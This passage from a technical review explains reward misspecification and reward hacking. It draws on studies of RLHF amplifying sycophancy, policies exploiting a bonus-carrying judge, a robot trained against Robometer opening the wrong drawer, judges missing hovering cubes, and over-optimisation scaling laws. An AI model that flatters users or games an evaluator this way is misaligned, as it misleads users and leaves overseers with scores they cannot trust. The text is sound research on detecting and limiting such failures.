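| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as on actions | not run |

Penalising visits made a large difference for glucose and a small one for traffic. These figures are optimistic because choosing the best penalty strength requires the true reward, which a developer doesn't have. Some versions also did worse, such as a χ² penalty on states alone, which reached only −2.18 in the traffic simulator, barely better than the base policy. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to diverge as developers train language models over long conversations and with tools.

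They describe the blocked on-ramps as "out-of-distribution", meaning that human drivers hardly ever stop there indefinitely. But average speed is a fixed formula that doesn't extrapolate from examples, so it would overrate a blocked ramp however often drivers caused one. The error is therefore a specification error that typical driving had hidden.

### How a familiar error grows

At the KL-regularised optimum, an outcome's share grows exactly when its weight, exp(E/β), exceeds the average weight under the base policy. When optimisation is mild, this roughly means that its score E exceeds the average score. A bad outcome's share can therefore grow even if good outcomes score higher, because it only has to beat the average, and most of the other outcomes may be worse.

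Answer C, for instance, scores 1, above the base policy's average of 0.40, so at a beta of 1 both C and the correct answer gain probability at the expense of B, the plainly wrong answer. Stronger optimisation can reverse C's gain. At a beta of 0.25, D's weight is so large that it pulls the average weight above C's, and C loses probability.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, turn this into a formula for any behaviour that a response either shows or does not show. If the base policy shows it with probability p, then

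change in p = p(1 − p) × (average weight with the behaviour − average weight without it) / (average weight overall).

For answer C at a beta of 1, the average weights are 2.72 with the behaviour, 1.59 without it and 1.70 overall. The change is 0.099 × 0.901 × 1.13/1.70, or about 0.059, which matches C's rise from 9.9% to 15.8%. The factor p(1 − p), here 0.099 × 0.901, is close to zero when the base policy almost always or almost never shows the behaviour, so mild optimisation changes such behaviours little. Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule but uses the scores' ranks instead of their sizes.

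### Raters who prefer agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. It often increases after training on human preferences. Shapira and colleagues use the amplification formula to trace this increase to raters.

Suppose a user's question contains a mistake, and some responses agree with it while others correct it. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can create a gap in score between the two groups. Each such pair has log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response. When the Bradley-Terry model can match the raters' choices exactly, agreeing responses score higher on average if and only if the average of these log-odds is positive.

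The learned reward can favour correction even when raters choose agreement in most comparisons. Suppose that in nine mixed pairs out of ten, the agreeing response wins 60% of the time (log-odds of 0.41). In the tenth, the correction is so good that the agreeing response wins only 1% of the time (log-odds of −4.60). Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, so the learned reward would favour correction and mild optimisation would reduce sycophancy.

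Raters may prefer responses that agree with the user because agreement feels supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief. They may also share the user's mistake and reward the response that matches their own view. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this effect of shared mistakes is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also grades the responses, but they do not test this.

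They tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Increasing N in best-of-N selection made the model more sycophantic on these prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the formula predicts.

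Sycophancy that comes from raters' preferences is specification error, because the raters' verdicts depart from the target. Shapira and colleagues differ only in vocabulary, calling it a feature of the preference data and reserving "specification failure" for rewards that are supposed to check correctness directly, such as unit tests. A more serious problem is that their experiment measured reward models' scores, not raters' verdicts. A reward model could favour agreement because its raters did, or because it gave high scores to unusual responses that its raters would have marked down. They cite earlier evidence that raters favour responses matching a user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness, so the first explanation is probably right for at least some prompts, though we can't tell how many from the 30% to 40% figure.

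Their proposed remedy subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief, just enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. They prove that this changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they do not test the remedy. It also requires a detector of agreement, which the policy might learn to fool. Raters can also introduce errors unrelated to agreement. For example, sustained strain may change what they reward. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for these effects.

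### Adding a known error to a judge

Researchers can be sure where an error comes from if they introduce it deliberately. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this with CHERRL, a training environment in which a language model grades responses against written criteria. One judge grades each response normally. A second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds one particular irrelevant feature. The policy trains on the sum of the grade and the bonus, while the researchers track the two separately.

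The researchers tested four features: particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and both judges used the larger Qwen3.5-27B. Each feature had one run on an instruction-following data set, VerInstruct, and one on a medical data set, HealthBench, for a total of eight runs. The researchers dated the start of hacking to the step at which both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses containing the feature had crossed a threshold.

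The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. In these, the total reward kept climbing while the normal judge's score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the policy did not learn to add blessings on VerInstruct or the special format on HealthBench. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare there for the policy to find in the time available. This hypothesis is consistent with the fact that training can reinforce only the responses it samples. At the exact optimum, the bonus would have multiplied the odds of the feature by the same factor however rare it was.

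The results on VerInstruct show how much the timing varied. The odds ratio, calculated over the first 60 steps, compares the odds of finding the feature in successful responses with the odds in unsuccessful ones. The next column shows how often Qwen3-4B could produce the feature when asked directly. The last column shows the trained model's score on an instruction-following benchmark. On the same benchmark, the untrained model scored 31.7 and a model trained without any bonus scored 33.3.

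| Feature | Hacking starts at step | Odds ratio | Produced on request | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 100% | 27.3 |
| Particular format | 301 | 0.86 | 66% | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 95% | 23.7 |
| Blessings | never | not given | 98.7% | not given |

Hacking started later for features with lower odds ratios, and HealthBench showed the same pattern. The proposed explanation is that a feature common in good responses is reinforced along with them, while a feature common in bad responses has to overcome the normal judge's low scores. This is plausible, but it rests on six runs. A second explanation concerns what happens after hacking starts. The format spread more slowly than the other exploited features, and Qwen3-4B was also much worse at producing it on request.

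All three hacked models in the table ended below the untrained model on the benchmark. On HealthBench, two of the three hacked models ended above their starting score of 42.8, at 44.4 and 43.2, while training without a bonus reached 47.4. If these scores stood for the true reward, neither model would count as hacking under the definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, even though the bonus had reduced how much each improved.

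### The wrong drawer

Ordinary checks can easily miss this, as a robotics experiment shows. Robometer is a reward model that estimates from video how well a robot has followed an instruction. In *CriticHack* (2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a robot policy against Robometer to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. An episode was a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed episode counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot opened the upper drawer, which started partly open, by more than 20 mm further. The simulator measured both outcomes from the drawers' positions, which were not an input to Robometer.

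Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows how those rates changed, in percentage points, with each policy tested on 512 episodes. The true reward is the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer opened.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, a second reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
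| Simulator's true reward | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Re-rendered Robometer | +14.1 | +1.9 |

All five Robometer runs and three further runs on another machine increased both outcomes. Whether the policy improved depends on the target. If opening the wrong drawer is as bad as opening the right one is good, the two changes cancel, but a developer who watched only the success rate would still have been satisfied.

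Checking Robometer's accuracy would not have revealed the problem either. A standard measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the initial policy's episodes, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 overall but only 0.539 against wrong-object failures. The overall figure was high because most failures were easy to tell from successes. In 352 of the 424 failures, neither drawer opened far enough to count, and against these the AUROC was 0.914. The other 72, or 17%, were wrong-object failures, so the overall AUROC is 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914, or 0.850.

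The amplification rule explains why training increased both successes and wrong-object failures. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, while the average over all episodes was 0.32. Both scored far above the clumsy episodes that made up most of the policy's behaviour, so both became more common at the expense of those episodes. Wrong-object failures could increase without scoring higher than successes.

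Stronger optimisation can produce the more familiar collapse, in which successes fall. In a simpler setup, Luo and colleagues froze the robot's policy and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed noise sequences, each leading the policy to behave differently. One training method concentrated on the sequences with the highest Robometer scores. In one of its runs, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 episodes, while successes fell from 12 to 4. This run meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, but the main experiment does not if success is the true reward.

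### Predictions, a real robot and a repair

The explanation uses only the initial policy's episodes and their scores, so Luo and colleagues could test it by making predictions about cases before training on them. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. They therefore compared the scores of the two outcomes in three arrangements of the cubes and predicted that stacking the decoy would become more common in only one.

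In that arrangement, Robometer gave wrong-object stacks an average of 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55. Training raised the rate of wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%. In each of the other two arrangements, the rate fell from 18% to 0%. Training on the simulator's true reward eliminated wrong-object stacks in all three arrangements.

In each of nine studies that trained the full policy, the rule correctly predicted whether the learned reward would produce more wrong-object outcomes than the true reward. Luo and colleagues made seven of these predictions before training and the other two, for plain Robometer on the drawer task, afterwards. The rule is less reliable at predicting the size of the difference. On the main drawer task, it predicted a rise of 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, but the rise over all eight Robometer runs was 10.2 points. Using the rule also requires judging which outcomes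 compete. The comparison was with all episodes on the drawer task but only with correct stacks for stacking, and choosing correctly took some knowledge of how the policy behaved.

The effect carried over to a physical robot arm. Luo and colleagues ran 120 trials of the initial policy and 120 for each training reward, with no further training on the robot. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the Robometer policies in 24.2% and the policies trained on the true reward in 10.0%. The two trained groups differed by 14.2 points (95% interval about 4 to 25), so it is fairly certain that the Robometer policies make this error more often, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Success rose under both rewards, to 17.5% and 20.0%.

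The repair removes the credit the robot earns for moving the wrong object. After each simulated episode, the program copies the final state, puts every object the instruction does not name back where it started, and renders the video frames again. Robometer then scores the new frames. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer back in its original position and the middle one still closed. The average score of wrong-object failures drops from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27.

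Training on this re-rendered reward gave almost the same results as the true reward on the drawer task. On the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, it eliminated wrong-object stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the resulting drawer policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, close to the rate for the true-reward policies. Rendering the frames a second time without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from moving them back. Giving a score of zero whenever an unnamed object moved also failed on the drawer task, because successful episodes often nudged the other drawers. The repair needs no human labels, but it requires training in a simulator that can move objects back.

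### Wrong from the start, but why?

Robometer was a misspecified reward for the drawer task by the definition at the start of this section. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in about one episode in seven, and Robometer overrated those episodes before anyone trained against it. Whether the error is also a specification error depends on the label standard.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) labelled training data of more than a million robot and human recordings. One of their methods pairs a recording with the instruction from a different recording and gives it a progress score of zero, so that correct behaviour for the wrong task scores zero. Under this rule, a robot that opens the cabinet's upper drawer scores zero when the instruction names the middle one. L and V are then both low, E is high, and the error lies between the evaluator and its label standard.

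It could still be either fitting error or extrapolation error. Two recordings with different instructions often come from different scenes and show quite different actions, so a model can learn to tell "open the drawer" from "pick up the cup" without learning which drawer is the middle one. Luo and colleagues rescored old episodes with new instructions and found that Robometer responded to the type of task but not to the object named. With "pick up the cup", all the scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", the episodes that had opened the top drawer scored 0.60, close to their 0.62 under the original instruction, and the episodes that had opened the middle drawer scored 0.75.

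If Robometer's training data contained few cases of the right action on the wrong object in the same scene, this is extrapolation error, because the outcomes were unfamiliar to the evaluator, though not to the policy. If the data contained many such cases and Robometer failed to learn from them, it is fitting error. Extrapolation error seems more likely, and Luo and colleagues recommend adding these cases to the training data. Robometer's existing rule would label the wrong-drawer episodes zero, which would push the scores in the right direction. By contrast, more comparisons from raters who favour agreement would only confirm the high scores of sycophantic answers.

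## Evaluators that fail on unfamiliar outcomes without being optimised against

Robometer scored the drawers incorrectly before anyone trained a policy on its scores, and training then made the error common. An evaluator can also fail when nobody trains or selects anything on its scores. Developers use evaluators to grade benchmarks and monitor deployed systems for failures, and in both uses the outcomes can change for reasons unrelated to the scores.

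In the pure form of this failure, the evaluator matches the label standard on familiar outcomes and nobody optimises against the evaluator, but it departs from that standard on outcomes that come up later. The designers' rule or their raters would have judged those later outcomes correctly, so the whole error lies in E − L.

### Many rules fit the same labels

RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, consists of pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. A reward model passes a pair if it gives the better response the higher score. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, noticed that the better response in every maths pair happened to put its final answer in a typeset box, while the worse one put it under the heading "Answer". A reward model could therefore pass every maths pair by preferring either the correct answer or the boxed one. If the formats were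 swapped, a model that preferred the box would fail every pair. When Wu and colleagues swapped them, accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%, which suggests that the scores depended partly on the box.

More pairs of the original kind would not separate the two rules. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves this more generally. If some outcomes occur in use but never in the training data, two label rules can agree everywhere else and give opposite verdicts on those outcomes. The training data are identical under both rules, so any learner ends up with the same evaluator, and each of its verdicts on those outcomes is wrong under one of the rules. If they make up 10% of outcomes in use, the evaluator must get at least 5% of all outcomes in use wrong under at least one of the rules.

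In practice, reward models often do well on new outcomes, because a network's design and earlier training favour some rules over others. But different designs favour different rules, so evaluators trained on the same labels can have different weaknesses. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares explicit reward models, which have their own scoring layer, with the implicit ones that DPO fits, using the same language model and comparisons for both. The implicit models were less robust to changes in wording, but they did as well or better when the subject matter changed.

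Any guarantee about new outcomes therefore needs an assumption that connects them to the old ones. For evaluators that give one of two verdicts, the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and his collaborators proved a bound that makes the assumption explicit:

error on new outcomes ≤ error on old outcomes + d/2 + λ*.

Two rules that the evaluator could have learned may disagree more or less often on the new outcomes than on the old ones, and d/2 is the largest such difference in disagreement rate for any pair. The last term, λ*, is the lowest total error that any single learnable rule achieves on the old and new outcomes together.

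The bound can be too loose to help, as the maths pairs show. The correctness rule and the box rule never disagree on the original pairs and always disagree on the swapped ones, so d/2 is 1. If the evaluator could have learned the correctness rule, λ* is 0. The bound then limits the error only to at most 100%. In other cases d/2 may be small, and a developer can estimate it without labels for the new outcomes. But λ* depends on those labels, so a developer who has none must assume that a single rule is accurate on both sets.

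### The generalisation gap

*From Approximation to Emergence* defines a reward-model generalisation gap as a mismatch between the average preference loss on responses from the policy that generated the comparison data and the average loss on responses from the optimised policy.

The four answers from earlier show how the gap can arise. The evaluator scored the correct answer A at 1, the plainly wrong answer B at 0 and the odd string D at 3. If raters always choose A over B and D, the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.31 for a comparison of A with B and 2.13 for a comparison of A with D. The same reward model therefore has an average loss of 0.33 if one comparison in 100 involves D, and 1.22 if half of them do.

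The definition refers to the optimised policy, so it is written for shifts that training causes. The same subtraction also works for responses to a new group of users, or for responses from a policy that developers trained on some other signal. The definition has to be widened in this way to cover evaluators that fail without being optimised against.

If a reward model rewards flattery exactly as its raters do, on both old and new responses, it has no generalisation gap, no matter how large its specification error is.

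### A better policy with harder failures

*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how a fixed judge performs when the policy it monitors improves for reasons other than optimisation against that judge. A simulated robot arm had to put a 4 cm cube into a tray. After each attempt, Qwen3.8-27B, a model that accepts images as well as text, judged whether the robot had completed the task from the final picture taken by a low camera in front of the tray. The simulator used the positions of the objects to determine whether the attempt had actually succeeded, which required the cube to lie still on the tray floor and the gripper to have let go.

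The policy was a scripted controller with adjustable settings, such as how far to lower the cube and whether to release it. In each round, the program drew 100 combinations of settings, tried them, kept the ones the simulator confirmed as successes, and refitted the distribution of settings to those. The judge's verdicts did not influence this training, whereas in *CriticHack* the learned reward trained the policy.

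One control kept drawing from the initial distribution, and another refitted the distribution to all 100 attempts, failures included. Each version ran 20 times with different random seeds, with 500 scored attempts per run.

A frequent failure was the hover, in which the gripper still held the cube, with the cube's underside more than 6 mm above the tray floor. The table gives averages over the 20 runs.

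| | Untrained | Refitted to all attempts | Trained on confirmed successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes, share of attempts | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Hovers, share of attempts | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Hovers that the judge accepted as successes | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Hovers below the tray's rim | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |
| Accepted hovers, share of attempts | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |

Training reduced undetected hovers from 5.0% of attempts to 0.9%. But the judge became less reliable as an alarm when a hover did happen, because it now missed half of them instead of just under a third. The miss rate rose by 18.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 9.7 to 28.1.

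The explanation is the tray's rim, which stands 20 mm above the tray's floor. The gap beneath the cube is easy to see when the arm holds the cube above the rim, but the rim can hide the gap from the front camera when the arm holds the cube lower. In a separate probe, Guan and colleagues had the arm hold the cube at two heights above the rim and two below it, in the same 40 scenes. The judge accepted 0 of the 160 high hovers and 148 of the 160 low ones.

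An earlier test of the judge had included only high hovers. The judge accepted none of them, so under the researchers' procedure this combination of judge, task and camera counted as having no blind spot. A developer with the same test results would have had good reason to trust the judge on hovers.

Guan and colleagues call this change in the failures that reach a fixed judge coverage shift. Their counts make it possible to check how much of the increase the mix of heights explains. Pooling the runs, the judge accepted 86% of the untrained policy's hovers below the rim and 6% of the others. Of the trained policy's hovers, 52% were below the rim. If the judge had accepted low and high hovers at the same two rates as before, it would have accepted 47.8% of the trained policy's hovers. The actual pooled figure was 49.1%, up from 31.2% for the untrained policy, so the mix accounts for nearly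 all of the increase. (Two height bands are a coarse division, and Guan and colleagues don't claim that the judge's responses were identical within each band.)

Selecting successes caused only part of the shift. Refitting to all attempts left the success rate unchanged but raised the judge's acceptance of hovers by 10.3 points. Keeping only the successes added another 8.6 points (95% interval 1.4 to 15.8). Refitting has an effect because the initial heights were spread evenly between 4 and 50 mm, while the refitted heights had to follow a log-normal distribution, which puts more weight on low values. Guan and colleagues calculate that an ideal log-normal fit raises the share of commanded heights below 20 mm from 35% to 41% without any selection.

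The controller's design probably explains much of the rest. It used one height setting whether or not it released the cube, so as training lowered successful placements, it also lowered the cube in the few attempts where the gripper never opened. Training could not eliminate those attempts because the software capped the probability of release at 98%, and every run reached that cap after the first refit. Guan and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but have not tested it by removing the cap or using separate height settings for attempts with and without a release.

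In an earlier run of the same setting, they had also trained a policy on the judge's verdicts. That policy produced 469 hovers in 10,000 attempts, compared with 176 for a policy trained on confirmed successes, so training on the judge's verdicts left many more failures in place. However, the judge accepted about half of the hovers from each policy, with a difference in acceptance rate of −2.5 points (95% interval −8.8 to 3.8). A developer who found that a judge accepted half of a policy's failures could not infer from that alone that the policy had learned to exploit the judge.

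The experiment did not examine whether Qwen3.8-27B's training data included scenes like these, so it is unclear whether the judge's mistake is extrapolation error in the strict sense. The camera angle also affected its judgements. It accepted none of the 160 low hovers when shown pictures from directly above, and all 160 when shown pictures from an oblique angle. If the front view contains too little evidence, a second camera would help more than extra training pictures from the first one.

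The main result comes from one combination of judge, task and camera, in simulation, under a protocol the researchers revised after seeing earlier results. The trained policy left only 4 to 15 hovers per run. Guan and colleagues also warn that a neural policy might lack the link between release height and holding height. The experiment shows that a monitor can weaken in this way while the policy improves, but gives little idea of how often this happens.

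### Rewording and translation

For text, researchers can deliberately alter the inputs and check how the scores change. Wu and colleagues applied 28 kinds of change to RewardBench, including typing errors, paraphrases, added quotation marks and reformatted code. They usually changed both responses in a pair in the same way, so the better one should have stayed better and raters did not need to judge the new pair. They designed the changes by hand and did not search for ones that would fool a particular reward model.

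The table shows how often a reward model with standard training ranked the pairs correctly, where guessing would achieve 50%.

| Type of prompt | Original pairs | Changed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% |

Some of the changes were harsher than those in ordinary use. One added the comment "bad" to every line of the better program and "good" to every line of the worse one. Paraphrasing alone, which is closer to what users do, caused a drop of 4.9 to 11.8 points. This may slightly overstate the error, since a language model wrote the paraphrases and may sometimes have altered the meaning.

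*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which translating the prompts lowered a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 70.29%. Replacing some words in the responses with random ones lowered it more, to 65.69%, but that drop is harder to interpret. Random words can damage a good response enough that raters would change their verdict too, in which case the model's changed ranking would be correct.

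Language models acting as judges can do much worse outside English. *BabelJudge* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small judge, in four languages. One test checked whether its verdict stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. In Swahili, the verdict stayed the same only 48% of the time, so it often depended on which answer came first. Larger judges may be steadier, but other models have the problem too. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites Fu and Liu, who tested five judges in 25 languages and found an average agreement of about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was even lower in languages with little training text, including for judges with multilingual training.

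### Outcomes with no settled verdict

Nearly all of these outcomes had a correct verdict. A cube still in the gripper is not in place, and the better of two answers is normally still better after a paraphrase. But sometimes the correct verdict is unclear under the label standard. Suppose raters follow a guide that says to mark down any response that deceives the user. The guide works well for factual questions, but then users start asking the model to speak as a parent who has died. The people who wrote the guide never considered this case, and some raters call a convincing performance deception while others call it what the user asked for.

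Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls the general problem model splintering. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, describes it as a ubiquitous problem in which features or concepts shift as the world changes.

In Armstrong's formal account, a model of the world consists of features, the situations in which the model applies, and the probabilities that connect the features. A refined model may add features or cover more situations. A reward defined on the old model can be extended to the refined one in several ways that match the old reward wherever the old model applied. The reward splinters if the natural ways of extending it give different rewards in new situations. For example, suppose every object in a factory is either a smooth red cube or a furry blue egg, and the reward is the number of red objects. Counting smooth objects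 gives the same total as counting red ones, but the totals differ once a furry red cube arrives.

Here, as with the boxed maths answers, two rules agreed on all the old cases, but everyone knew which rule the maths benchmark was meant to test. Armstrong separates AI errors that people can see from cases in which people are themselves uncertain. The low hovers are of the first kind, which more feedback can correct. If people have not decided what they think, asking them again may only produce more disagreement.

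Armstrong proposes concept extrapolation as a response. His sequence of posts, *Concept Extrapolation*, defines it as the skill of safely extending a concept, feature or goal from a narrow training situation to a more general one. He argues that AI systems need this skill because training data are always insufficient, and that humans have it to some degree.

Where L has no settled value, there is no true function for the evaluator to reproduce, so it is doubtful that the evaluator can be called well specified for such outcomes. Raters who are asked to choose will choose something, but their choices do not necessarily give L a settled value. If they split evenly between a response that plays the parent and one that declines, the Bradley-Terry fit gives both the same score, as it would if every rater thought the two equally good. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that averaging meaningful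 disagreement can erase the structure that developers most need to keep. The split might also change with a small edit to the guide, which would make it poor evidence of what anyone wants.

An evaluator can still be well specified for the outcomes on which the standard gives stable verdicts, and developers can require any extension to preserve those verdicts. But this requirement does not determine how to judge new cases, since counting red objects and counting smooth ones both satisfy it. The word "safely" in Armstrong's definition does not determine this either, because judging whether an extension is safe requires a further standard.

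Armstrong answers that nobody needs a complete standard in advance. People extend their moral rules one case at a time, guided by views about what counts as an improvement, and he thinks AI systems could learn to do the same. Developers can similarly revise the rating guide when a new kind of request appears. Until they do, an evaluator's low score for playing the parent is neither right nor wrong by the label standard. The score becomes an error that new labels can correct if the revised guide permits the performance, and is right if the guide forbids it.

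## When optimisation moves outcomes beyond the evaluator's training data

In the tray experiment, the judge's verdicts did not affect which failures it later assessed. When developers train a policy on an evaluator's scores, the scores affect which responses become common, and after enough training most responses may be unlike anything in the evaluator's training data. This is policy-induced shift, and it can make a single incident, such as the optimised gibberish, both reward hacking and a failure to extrapolate. Some researchers go further and attribute reward hacking in general to distribution shift.

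### A gold model in place of raters

To observe over-optimisation, researchers need to measure the true value of a policy's responses at many points in training. Human labels are too expensive for this. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a trained reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true value. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they marked the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and measured the gold reward along the way.

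One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer a 12-million-parameter proxy selected as the number of samples, N, increased.

| N | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
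| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score jumps about on a single prompt, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve that rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the curve for each method of optimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the average gain in gold reward is

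best-of-N selection: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d).

The constants α and β differ for each method and proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first and β how soon it starts to fall. With best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

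Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-N (illustrative, not measured). The gold reward then peaks at d = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25. The KL divergence of best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so this peak corresponds to about 1,400 samples per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples, far more than any developer would draw.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then found that it still fitted well up to N = 60,000. This makes it more credible than a formula fitted only to existing data. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the base policy.

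Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so equal divergence does not mean equal optimisation. Plotting the gold reward against the proxy score made the two methods look more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence. It only made training settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the run early would. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

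Larger proxies gave higher peaks. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted all the proxy sizes, while β fell steadily as the proxies grew. The size of the policy mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. (They tried only these two sizes.)

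More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, whereas a single pass over 8,000 different ones clearly helped.

Gao and colleagues expect that most of the eventual fall in gold reward comes from responses leaving the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length without limit. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. This explanation is plausible, but the curves alone cannot confirm it because they show how far the gold reward fell, not which errors the policy exploited.

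### Later work on the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods, which do not use a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. In its simplified model, each response has an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 ln N). Since best-of-N has a KL divergence of roughly ln N, this suggests that a policy with a divergence of at most K can gain no more than σ√(2K), and the paper proves this limit for any such policy.

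The data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in this model they contain no information about any other response. Combining the limits gives

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the probability that a given response is a candidate answer to the prompt. If p is 1, then 600 comparisons support a gain of at most 3.8σ and 300,000 support at most 5.2σ, so 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by only 37%. The bound also suggests how far to optimise. With 600 comparisons, a divergence above about 7 cannot raise the ceiling any further, and with 300,000 the figure is about 13.

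Aouad and colleagues construct an ideal proxy that scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. A response that appears in no comparison gets the average score. With this proxy, any policy's expected gold reward equals its expected proxy score, so optimisation stops raising the expected gold reward once it has used all the information in the comparisons, but never lowers it. The fall in Gao and colleagues' curves therefore requires proxies that score some responses higher than the labels justify, like the earlier example's score of 3 for a string no rater had seen.

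Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, one based on √M explained 80.3%, and a straight line explained 57.1%. The first two fitted almost equally well for this proxy, and ln M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, √(ln M) fitted better with noise-free labels. It seems safe to conclude that returns to extra comparisons diminish steeply, but the exact formula is less certain. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, and they leave policy training and human labels to future work.

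### The argument from distribution shift

Johannes Ackermann, Takashi Ishida and Masashi Sugiyama give a careful version of the claim that over-optimisation is distribution shift, in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers fit the reward model to comparisons between responses from the base policy.
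2. No setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the raters' true reward.
3. Training changes how often the policy produces each response.
4. The parameters that fit best on the base policy's responses are therefore generally not the ones that fit best on the current policy's responses.

Write θ_base for the parameters with the lowest average Bradley-Terry loss on unlimited comparisons of base-policy responses, and θ_now for the parameters with the lowest average loss on the current policy's responses. Then

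loss_now(θ_base) ≥ loss_now(θ_now).

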